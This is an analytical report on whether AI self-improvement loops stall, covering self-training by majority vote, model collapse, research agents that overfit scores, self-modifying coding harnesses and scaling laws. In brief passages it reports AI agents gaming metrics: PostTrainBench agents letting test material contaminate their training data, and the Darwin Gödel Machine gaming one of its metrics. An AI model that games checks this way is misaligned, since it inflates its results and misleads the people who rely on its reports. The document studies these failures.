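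The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After training, it was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce, so training by majority vote had done more than reinforce the answers the model already favoured.

But most of the gain came from sharpening. On 500 test problems, voting raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 points for training with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer, a better sign of whether the model could solve problems it previously could not, rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with voting, but to 84.5 per cent with true answers. Voting thus delivered about 90 per cent of the gain from true answers on the first measure and about a quarter on the second.

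These results also don't rule out a later collapse. The runs were short, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined. A habit of giving the same answer to every problem is a shared error that does not cancel out.

### Systems that write their own problems

A fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy, so some systems also generate new ones. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes and solves coding tasks. It might write a short program and an input. A Python interpreter then runs the program on that input to find the correct output, which the model has to predict. In other tasks, the model must find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples.

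When the model proposes tasks, it receives a higher reward for harder ones, but none for tasks that it solves on every attempt or on no attempt. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Zhao and colleagues used no human-written problems or answers for this training, yet their coding models improved by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

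Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the Python check as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them. The most common of the Solver's ten answers serves as the correct one. If a share p of its answers agrees with that choice, the Challenger earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

before a penalty for repetitive problems. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. This steers the Challenger towards problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, but those are also problems on which a vote is less trustworthy.

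*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's self-made labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent. In VisPlay, a similar system for models that interpret images, label accuracy fell from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds as the model that wrote the questions became stronger.

Performance in R-Zero also rose and then fell. The average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model went from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 after the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, and larger models also declined, but later.

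Checking answers with Python, an outside check, did not bring a larger gain at the start. When Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero scored 3.5 points higher in maths than Absolute Zero, which uses Python. The comparison somewhat favours R-Zero, which trained on maths problems while Absolute Zero trained on code. Python's advantage is that its checks stay correct as the tasks become harder.

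Performance does not always decline after a few rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains image-reading models without outside data, and its 8-billion-parameter model's average score in visual maths rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds. After two more rounds, average accuracy was 56.6 per cent and still improving. Five rounds are too few to show where it would level off.

### Model collapse and the role of real data

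Models trained in a loop on generated text can also degrade without any grading. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and errors built up. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. The researchers called this degradation *model collapse*. It differs from the collapse under majority voting, where a reward pushes the model towards a bad shortcut.

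Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why pure imitation has no tendency to improve a model. If the current model produces text with probabilities Q and its successor assigns probabilities R, the successor's average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The first term is the unpredictability of the text, which the successor cannot change. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, which reaches its minimum of zero when R = Q, so a perfectly trained successor is an exact copy of its teacher.

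In practice, each generation learns from a limited sample, so chance removes some of the variety. Zenil and colleagues measure variety in a simple version of this process by the probability that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, that probability falls by a fraction 1/N per generation, on average. With 1,000 outputs per generation, it halves after about 693 generations.

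Zenil and colleagues state that the calculation describes copying without selection, not the training of neural networks in general. Adding a test, an experiment or a filter creates a different process, which may improve the model. Majority voting is a filter, so the result doesn't show that voting must fail.

Keeping the original data can also prevent model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data in every generation with adding the new synthetic data to everything that came before. Replacement made their language models steadily worse, while accumulation did not. They also analysed a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Under replacement, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. Under accumulation, it is multiplied by

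1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by only 1.55.

The share of real data can even shrink towards zero, as it does under accumulation. In a separate model, Zenil and colleagues mix a share of real data into each generation. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the difference between the trained model and the real data eventually disappears. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original difference will always remain. The outcome depends on the total influence of the real data over time.

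Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which larger training sets eventually stopped helping when even a tiny share of the data was synthetic. But developers who keep their real data and filter what they add avoid the conditions of the jackrabbit experiment, so model collapse is a weak reason to expect a stall. Avoiding collapse only preserves what the model learned from the data, though, and further improvement needs a way to tell better outputs from worse ones.

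### Outside verifiers and the blind spots of Go

An outside verifier's verdict does not depend on what the model believes. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however confident the model is. He et al. point out that a compiler doesn't get worse at checking code as the model improves. With an outside verifier, the model gets no reward for methods that worked under voting, such as giving the same answer every time.

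The first premise is much weaker for these loops, but they cover a limited range of work. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows without showing that it is useful. Zenil and colleagues add that a fixed score defines a bounded task, whereas a system that improved across many fields would also have to improve how it judges success.

Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory, shows how far a loop with an exact objective can get. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Its only outside information was the rules, which also determined who had won. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

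Even training on an exact objective left serious gaps in play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, an openly available program that had also learned mainly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did so by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well in general. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

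KataGo's training correctly recorded who won each game, but the opponents were versions of KataGo itself. They seldom created these positions and did not learn to exploit a weakness they shared. Its success in self-play therefore overstated its ability to beat every kind of opponent, which is a form of overfitting to an objective. KataGo still became far stronger than people in ordinary play, so such overfitting can leave a system unreliable without stalling its progress.

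The weakness has proved hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including further training on the positions that had fooled KataGo. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

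## Whether gains made by AI research agents hold beyond the target metric

In most automated AI research, an agent edits training code, training data or the software it uses, tests the result, and keeps the change if the score goes up. The score normally comes from a benchmark or held-back data, so the agent cannot succeed just by agreeing with itself, as a model training on its own answers can. The risk is that a change raises the score without improving performance on anything else.

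### How a research agent searches

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) describes such an agent as a search through possible programs. In each round, a selection rule picks an existing program, a language model writes a new version of it, and a *fitness function* scores the new version. The language model may fix a bug, try one improvement or combine two programs. Under the simplest rule, *greedy search*, the agent always works on the highest-scoring program. Under other rules, it sometimes returns to a weaker program that might lead to a better one. When time runs out, the agent submits the highest-scoring program.

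That score is only a proxy for quality. In machine learning, developers usually split their data into three parts. The program learns from the *training* data, the agent uses the *validation* data to choose between programs, and the *test* data stay hidden until the end. The difference between validation and test performance is the *generalisation gap*.

Toledo and colleagues measured this gap on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The agents had 24 hours for each competition and earned a medal if their test score would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The validation scores of AIDE, an established greedy agent, kept improving throughout the 24 hours, but its medal rate on the test data levelled off and then slipped slightly.

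The agents had often found better programs than the ones they submitted. Choosing the final program by its test score would have raised their medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, a large difference given that the best agent's rate was 47.7 per cent. For the two agents that didn't search greedily, this change alone would have raised medal rates as much as using test scores throughout the search. For the greedy agents, it would have achieved more than 60 per cent of that gain. These figures somewhat overstate the loss from choosing the wrong program, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck.

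### Overfitting or bad measurement

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the lost progress. In earlier agents, each program calculated its own validation score, often on its own random split of the data. A bad program could rank first because of a lucky split or a bug in its scoring code, and the agent would then build on it. The researchers instead used one fixed split for all programs, hid the answers from the agent and scored the programs in a separate system. They also set aside some data solely for choosing the final program.

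They compared the two approaches on 30 Kaggle competitions, recording the percentage of rival human entries that the agent would have beaten:

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scores itself | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-scoring, the agent made no progress after the first day. With fixed evaluation, it kept improving.

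Test results kept improving over time when the final program was chosen by its score on the data that guided the agent's search, and choosing by the unused data instead made little difference. If the agent had overfitted the search data, test results should have worsened. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame noisy evaluation for the earlier decline. This agrees with the forest-cover experiment by Sun and colleagues, where reusing the same examples inflated the gain only slightly.

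The comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute. Even with good evaluation, tripling the time from 24 to 72 hours added only 4.2 points, partly because each further point means beating stronger human competitors.

A test set also stops protecting against overfitting once developers act on its results. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), another study on MLE-bench Lite, the developers saw their agent's grades between rounds of work, and those grades influenced what they built next. The paper therefore presents its medal count as a record of the whole campaign, not as an estimate of how a finished agent would do on a single attempt.

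The same thing can happen across a whole field. Developers have been improving agents against the same 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite for over a year, and by June 2026 the agent in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) had reached a medal rate of 86 per cent. Much of the rise since 2025 is probably real, because agents still have to predict answers they cannot see. However, Toledo and colleagues note that language models may have read about these competitions, or similar ones, in training.

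### Gains that carry over to other models and tasks

Hidden examples of the same task are a fairly easy test. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked whether improvements also carried over to other models and benchmarks. Their system is a coding agent that rewrites its own *harness*, the software tools and procedures through which its language model works, while the model itself stays fixed. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark.

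It keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower. Useful changes included tools for viewing and editing part of a file instead of the whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

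On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, the success rate rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was almost a third smaller, but the success rate still more than doubled. The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks, so the gain on new tasks alone was probably a little smaller still.

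A separate run used SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. Zhang and colleagues then gave the resulting harness to other language models and tried it on Polyglot. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | Original harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
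| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The harness developed on SWE-bench helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, even more than it helped the model used in the search. On Polyglot, it scored close to the 30.7 per cent reached by the harness developed on that benchmark. The Polyglot harness transferred much less well to SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original harness. That is nine more tasks out of 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

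Zhang and colleagues interpret the transfers as evidence of general skill rather than overfitting. The uneven results suggest that the choice of target matters. SWE-bench tasks can require changes to several files in a large project, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file. Tools built for SWE-bench may work on Polyglot simply because its tasks are easier.

The improvements also made the agent better at improving itself. When the researchers made the original agent write all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, whereas the self-modifying version kept improving. But all of these tests were in programming, an unusually favourable case because the benchmark measures roughly the skill that the agent needs to rewrite itself.

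*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the field, reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed one of its metrics, but argues that the main result stands because people kept control of the verification. The survey describes other harnesses that transferred well. One of them, LIFE-HARNESS, was developed using a model with only 4 billion parameters and then helped 17 other models without any retraining. Most of the failures it fixed came from problems such as badly formed commands, which cause problems for any model using the same software.

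For some systems, nobody has measured whether the gains transfer to other tasks. A harness called HarnessX produced an average gain of 14.5 per cent across five benchmarks, but its developers evaluated it on the same tasks they had used to improve it. The gains may well transfer, but that experiment cannot show whether they do.

### From small models to larger ones

An improvement found on a small model is of little use to an AI company if it disappears at a larger scale. Karpathy's autoresearch is a modest test of this. The agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the validation loss falls or restores the old version if it doesn't.

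According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, on a model that Karpathy had already tuned carefully by hand. The changes worked together, including on a model with twice as many layers. They cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. RepoPilot, which summarises code repositories, lists a later record of 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026, apparently also from autoresearch.

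Some of the 20 accepted changes could have been lucky, since 700 attempts were scored on the same data. The larger model trained faster with the changes, which is good evidence that most of the benefit was real. But both models are tiny by current standards, and gains that hold when depth doubles are only weak evidence of gains in a leading model, which is far larger. The result also doesn't address Lambert's objection that a lower loss may not make a model more useful.

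Under Karpathy's proposal for AI companies, groups of agents would tune small models and then promote the most promising ideas "to increasingly larger scales" (Fortune, 2026). This provides a safeguard because each promotion tests the idea again under new conditions, filtering out changes that help only small models. Karpathy conceded that this would be much more complex in practice. The autoresearch code had 630 lines, and the training code for leading models is orders of magnitude longer.

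Overfitting can slow such a loop down, but a greedy loop can also stop improving because it has used up the nearby improvements, even if every gain so far was real. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning problems. A simple greedy agent did almost as well as the best one, which used a more elaborate search. Greedy search tended to work where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were scarce. An agent that broadened its search whenever progress stalled did better than all six.

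### Agents that post-train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to that of an AI company. Each agent received a small base model (one that has had only pretraining), a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one high-end chip. The agent had to find or create its own data and write its own training code. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, coding, science, creative writing, health advice and *function calling*, which means writing correctly formatted commands for other software.

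In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' weighted average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1. Progress had been fast, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, had raised the score to only 9.9. But much of the improvement came from basic skills such as answering in the required format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, achieved about two-thirds of the best agent's gain, raising the base models' score to 18.1.

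Models trained by agents sometimes beat the official versions on narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's version scored 67. Another base model, SmolLM3-3B, reached 91 per cent, compared with 84 for its developers' version, even though the developers had specifically trained theirs to use tools.

These victories provide little evidence about the models' other abilities. Google's version also has to hold conversations, reason, write code and behave safely, whereas the agent had to improve only one score. Rank and colleagues expect ten hours of training on function calling to produce a more specialised model, but PostTrainBench tests each trained model only on its own target. Running each model on the other six benchmarks would show how much the specialisation reduced its performance on them. Lambert considers avoiding damage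 to other abilities a large part of what makes post-training hard, and PostTrainBench does not test for it.

Some agents also broke the rules, and an automated audit raised 23 flags for contamination, meaning that test material had influenced the training data. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so the published averages don't include their original scores. The agent behind the 89 per cent result broke the rules in some of its function-calling runs, which is a reason to treat that figure with caution.

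Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But the link is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 per cent and had no flags. An agent could evidently do nearly as well without contamination.

By November 2026, researchers were testing much newer agents on PostTrainBench. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes agents that run on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved on earlier results by giving the agent a more structured workflow. One of them, AutoTrainess, guides the agent through planning, data preparation, training and evaluation.

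Higher scores from such systems partly reflect human work. *TrainExplorer* notes that AutoTrainess builds in human expertise about training. PostTrainBench also becomes a target as developers adapt their agents to its 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Lambert predicted that progress on it would quickly become distorted.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Companies with heavily AI-assisted research now produce the leading models, so the quality of those models' work is a test of the whole research loop, including its human staff. In November 2026, Hong tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but when Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard expected of an employee, Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65.

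In research tasks, the six models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They did better on some other work, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a loop that let them judge their own research could miss these weaknesses.

The 17-point gap doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra had overfitted to benchmarks, because an index that combines many tests can give the same score to models with different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the scores of two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

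The ranking also depends on which tasks the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although the researchers judged it bad at software engineering.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmarks can overstate usefulness: they often compare new AI systems with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Only the third reason involves optimising for the score, so the first two would leave a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness even if no developer had ever optimised for a benchmark.

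Work of this kind has also improved, at least at one company. In an October round of Epoch's test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's scored the same as its predecessor, although both companies' models rose on the index. Higher benchmark scores can therefore come with better work but don't guarantee it.

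### Whether overfitting stops the loop or slows it

If a steady share of every gain is false, a self-improvement loop slows but doesn't stop. About 70 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's apparent gain on Polyglot held up on the full benchmark. A loop that kept 70 per cent of each gain would need about 1.4 times as much apparent gain to make the same real progress. It would stop only if the real share fell to zero, as it did after the first day for the Kaggle agent that scored itself. Even in that case, better evaluation restored progress with the same language model and competitions.

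The outcome therefore depends on whether developers can find a better way to judge changes when the old one fails. One option is to measure many things at once, since a change that exploits a quirk of one test is unlikely to help on nine others. In the earlier example of selection from normally distributed candidates, half of the winner's score was real. Averaging ten such tests with independent errors would cut the error variance to a tenth and raise the real share to 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91 per cent.

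Errors that all the tests share do not average out. If half of the error variance is common to all ten, the real share is only 65 per cent, and adding more tests of the same kind cannot raise it above 67 per cent. A preference for easily graded tasks is one such shared error. More automatic benchmarks will not measure whether a model can recognise the main finding in a messy set of results.

Developers can check for that by trying the model on real work, as Epoch did. They don't have to test each of 700 small changes this way, because a fast loop can select changes by benchmark and people can then test the combined result before building on it. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions an Anthropic research project in which AI closed most of the gap on a benchmark by itself, but the result failed to transfer to production. The effort spent on it was wasted, but the company learned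 of a reason not to rely on the result.

As long as such checks exist and developers act on them, overfitting looks more likely to slow self-improvement than to stop it. The slowdown will probably be greatest for work such as choosing research directions, where it may take months to learn whether a decision was good. Agents can produce candidates faster, but this does not shorten the wait for that evidence.

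## Diminishing returns in training

The second premise of the case for a stall is that progress can slow even if every gain measured in a self-improvement loop is real, because each gain requires more resources than the last. Researchers can quantify this for training because they have fitted *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute.

### The Chinchilla formula

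The standard scaling law for pretraining comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. The researchers then fitted a formula to the final losses:

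loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nothing can predict text perfectly. The other two terms together make up the *reducible loss*. The constants a and b set their size, and the exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

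The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Halving the first term therefore takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute. Halving it again takes another 91-fold increase, bringing the total to more than 8,000 times the original compute.

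The compute needed to halve the reducible loss depends on the fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results from a different collection of text, assuming equal exponents, and found them to be about 0.353. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 51 times the compute. The fit also implies that a model trained with as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, could at best reach a loss of about 2.03, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Using 51 times as much compute would therefore lower the total loss by about 4 per cent.

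The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. By the Chinchilla formula, a 100-fold increase, balanced between model size and training data, does little more than halve the reducible loss, but small changes in loss can go with large changes in ability.

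The formula describes one way of training, and a better way can shift the curve, as Chinchilla did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Chinchilla's rule of thumb as 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. Those models were too big for the amount of text they learned from, so their developers could have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

Long extrapolations are also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to training runs that used less compute, tested it on runs that used more, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap grew. A forecast for a model with 91 times the compute is therefore an informed guess.

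### Which yardstick matters

Whether returns appear to diminish depends on the measurement scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points for each *e*-fold (about 2.718-fold) increase in training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. In their calculations, they define capability as exp(ECI), which is *e* raised to the power of the index. The table compares ECI and exp(ECI) with the reducible loss under the published Chinchilla exponents.

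| Training compute | Reducible loss | ECI | exp(ECI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 100% | Starting score | 1 |
| 10 times | 70% | +15 | 3 million |
| 100 times | 49% | +30 | 10 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 35% | +45 | 30 billion billion |

With each tenfold increase in compute, the loss falls by less than before, the index rises by the same 15 points, and the exponential of the index grows by a larger amount than before. Even on the index, each extra chip adds less than the last. Starting from one unit of compute, the first 15 points take nine more units and the next 15 take another ninety.

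None of these scales is the true one, and taking the exponential of the index doesn't make a model more useful. Progress on the next model depends on how much more research people and AI can do with the current one. If each extra point on the index raises research productivity by 1 per cent, ten times the training compute would raise productivity by 16 per cent. If each point raises it by 5 per cent, the same increase in compute would double productivity.

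The result of this comparison is the same on any scale. If someone stretched the index so that ten times the compute raised the score by 30 points instead of 15, each point would add less to research. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that their choice of exp(ECI) changes the individual figures in their model but not the strength of the feedback loop.

Steady gains on the index require exponential growth in effective compute. At 6.5 points per *e*-fold increase in effective compute, gaining 14 points every year requires it to grow about 8.6-fold every year. The slope is uncertain because companies have published little about training compute since 2024. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index since Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

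### Reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining. For reinforcement learning (RL), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted better:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

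For example, a model that starts at 30 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent and B = 1, would reach 45 per cent when compute reaches M. Three successive doublings of compute would then raise it to 50, 54 and just under 57 per cent. Pretraining loss also flattens towards a limit, but this curve directly measures the share of problems solved.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on these experiments, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths. They tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

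The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, although they slowed progress at first. A much larger model had an even higher ceiling and beat the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

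Some training recipes that did well in short runs did worse in long ones. This is a problem for research agents like Karpathy's autoresearch, which judges every change after five minutes of training. They could keep choosing recipes that improve quickly but level off at lower performance. As a partial remedy, Khatri and colleagues suggest using the early part of a run to estimate where each recipe's performance will level off, and comparing recipes on that estimate.

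The scale's upper limit of 100 doesn't explain a ceiling of 61 per cent. But these runs repeatedly used the same set of about 52,000 problems, and the formula explicitly assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. The model may have learned most of what those problems could teach it. New problems might have raised the ceiling, which is one reason developers invest in new training tasks.

### Ord's case that RL is running out

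Ord argued in November 2025 that RL had been worth the compute only because companies started with so little of it. He relies on charts of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, that plot its score on AIME, a maths competition, against two kinds of compute. Giving the model 100 times more compute to think about each answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more RL training raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

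On a logarithmic scale, the slope for RL is about half as steep, so raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent through RL should take four tenfold increases in compute (10,000 times as much) instead of two. A later chart fits this estimate. Across o1 and its successor o3, four tenfold increases raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Earlier studies suggest that a 100-fold increase in pretraining, the size of one GPT step, improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in thinking time. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking time does for the same gain, matching that step would take a millionfold increase in RL.

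Early increases in RL added little to the cost of training. When RL costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, using ten times more of it raises the total training bill by about 9 per cent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. xAI's charts suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from there would take five years of the world's electricity, and concludes that most further gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer thinking, which users pay for every time they run the model.

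Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking often gives more for the money, but calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with most of the numbers removed. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. The slope depends on the training recipe too. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older method, though at far smaller scales. By Ord's reasoning, doubling the slope would cut the increase needed from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

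The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to the future cost of RL. Ord's point about the starting level is stronger. A company can raise RL compute from 1 to 100 per cent of its pretraining compute only once, and after that, further tenfold increases are expensive whatever the slope.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

Even cheap RL would have limited value if it could only bring out what a model already knew. Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether it could do more, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but that the original models solved more problems when both got many attempts. In the ProRL project, Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and reported that it found solutions the original model could not.

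Simple arithmetic shows how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves one 40 per cent of the time and the other 0.1 per cent of the time. The model's average score is about 20 per cent with one attempt at each problem and 82 per cent with 1,024. If RL raises the first probability to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.01 per cent, the average score with one attempt more than doubles, to 45 per cent, but the score with 1,024 attempts drops from 82 to 55 per cent.

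Cheng and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems. The most common result, especially in maths, was the one Yue and colleagues had reported, in which models improved with one attempt but got worse with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a task the 14-billion-parameter model had rarely solved, training raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. The training data also affected the results. On one set of coding problems, adding 5,000 coding examples to the maths training reversed the direction of the change at 1,024 attempts.

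They also compared how the larger model solved 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the answers after RL used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

Those approaches may not be new to the model. If the original model used an approach in 2 per cent of its answers, a sample of 16 answers would miss it 72 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model picks each of its existing approaches can alone produce gains and losses at 1,024 attempts.

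The distinction matters less on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If RL raises its reliability to 99.9 per cent per step, the chance becomes 37 per cent. The model could already do every step, but now it can complete a task that was practically out of reach. Even if RL only makes good steps more likely, this limits a self-improvement loop less than it sounds, provided that the original model gets the steps right often enough for RL to reward them.

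RL can also make useful but rare approaches disappear. In the same experiments, on many tasks outside maths, one model improved while the other got worse, even though both were trained on identical data. Maths scores alone would not have shown a developer which abilities were getting worse.

### Running out of text

In the Chinchilla formula, if compute keeps growing but the supply of text doesn't, the data term, b/D^β, stays fixed however large the model becomes. In the fit from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the data term and the model-size term are equal at Gopher's compute budget. If the supply of text ended at the 1.37 trillion tokens recommended for that budget, even an infinitely large model would remove only half of the reducible loss remaining at that point.

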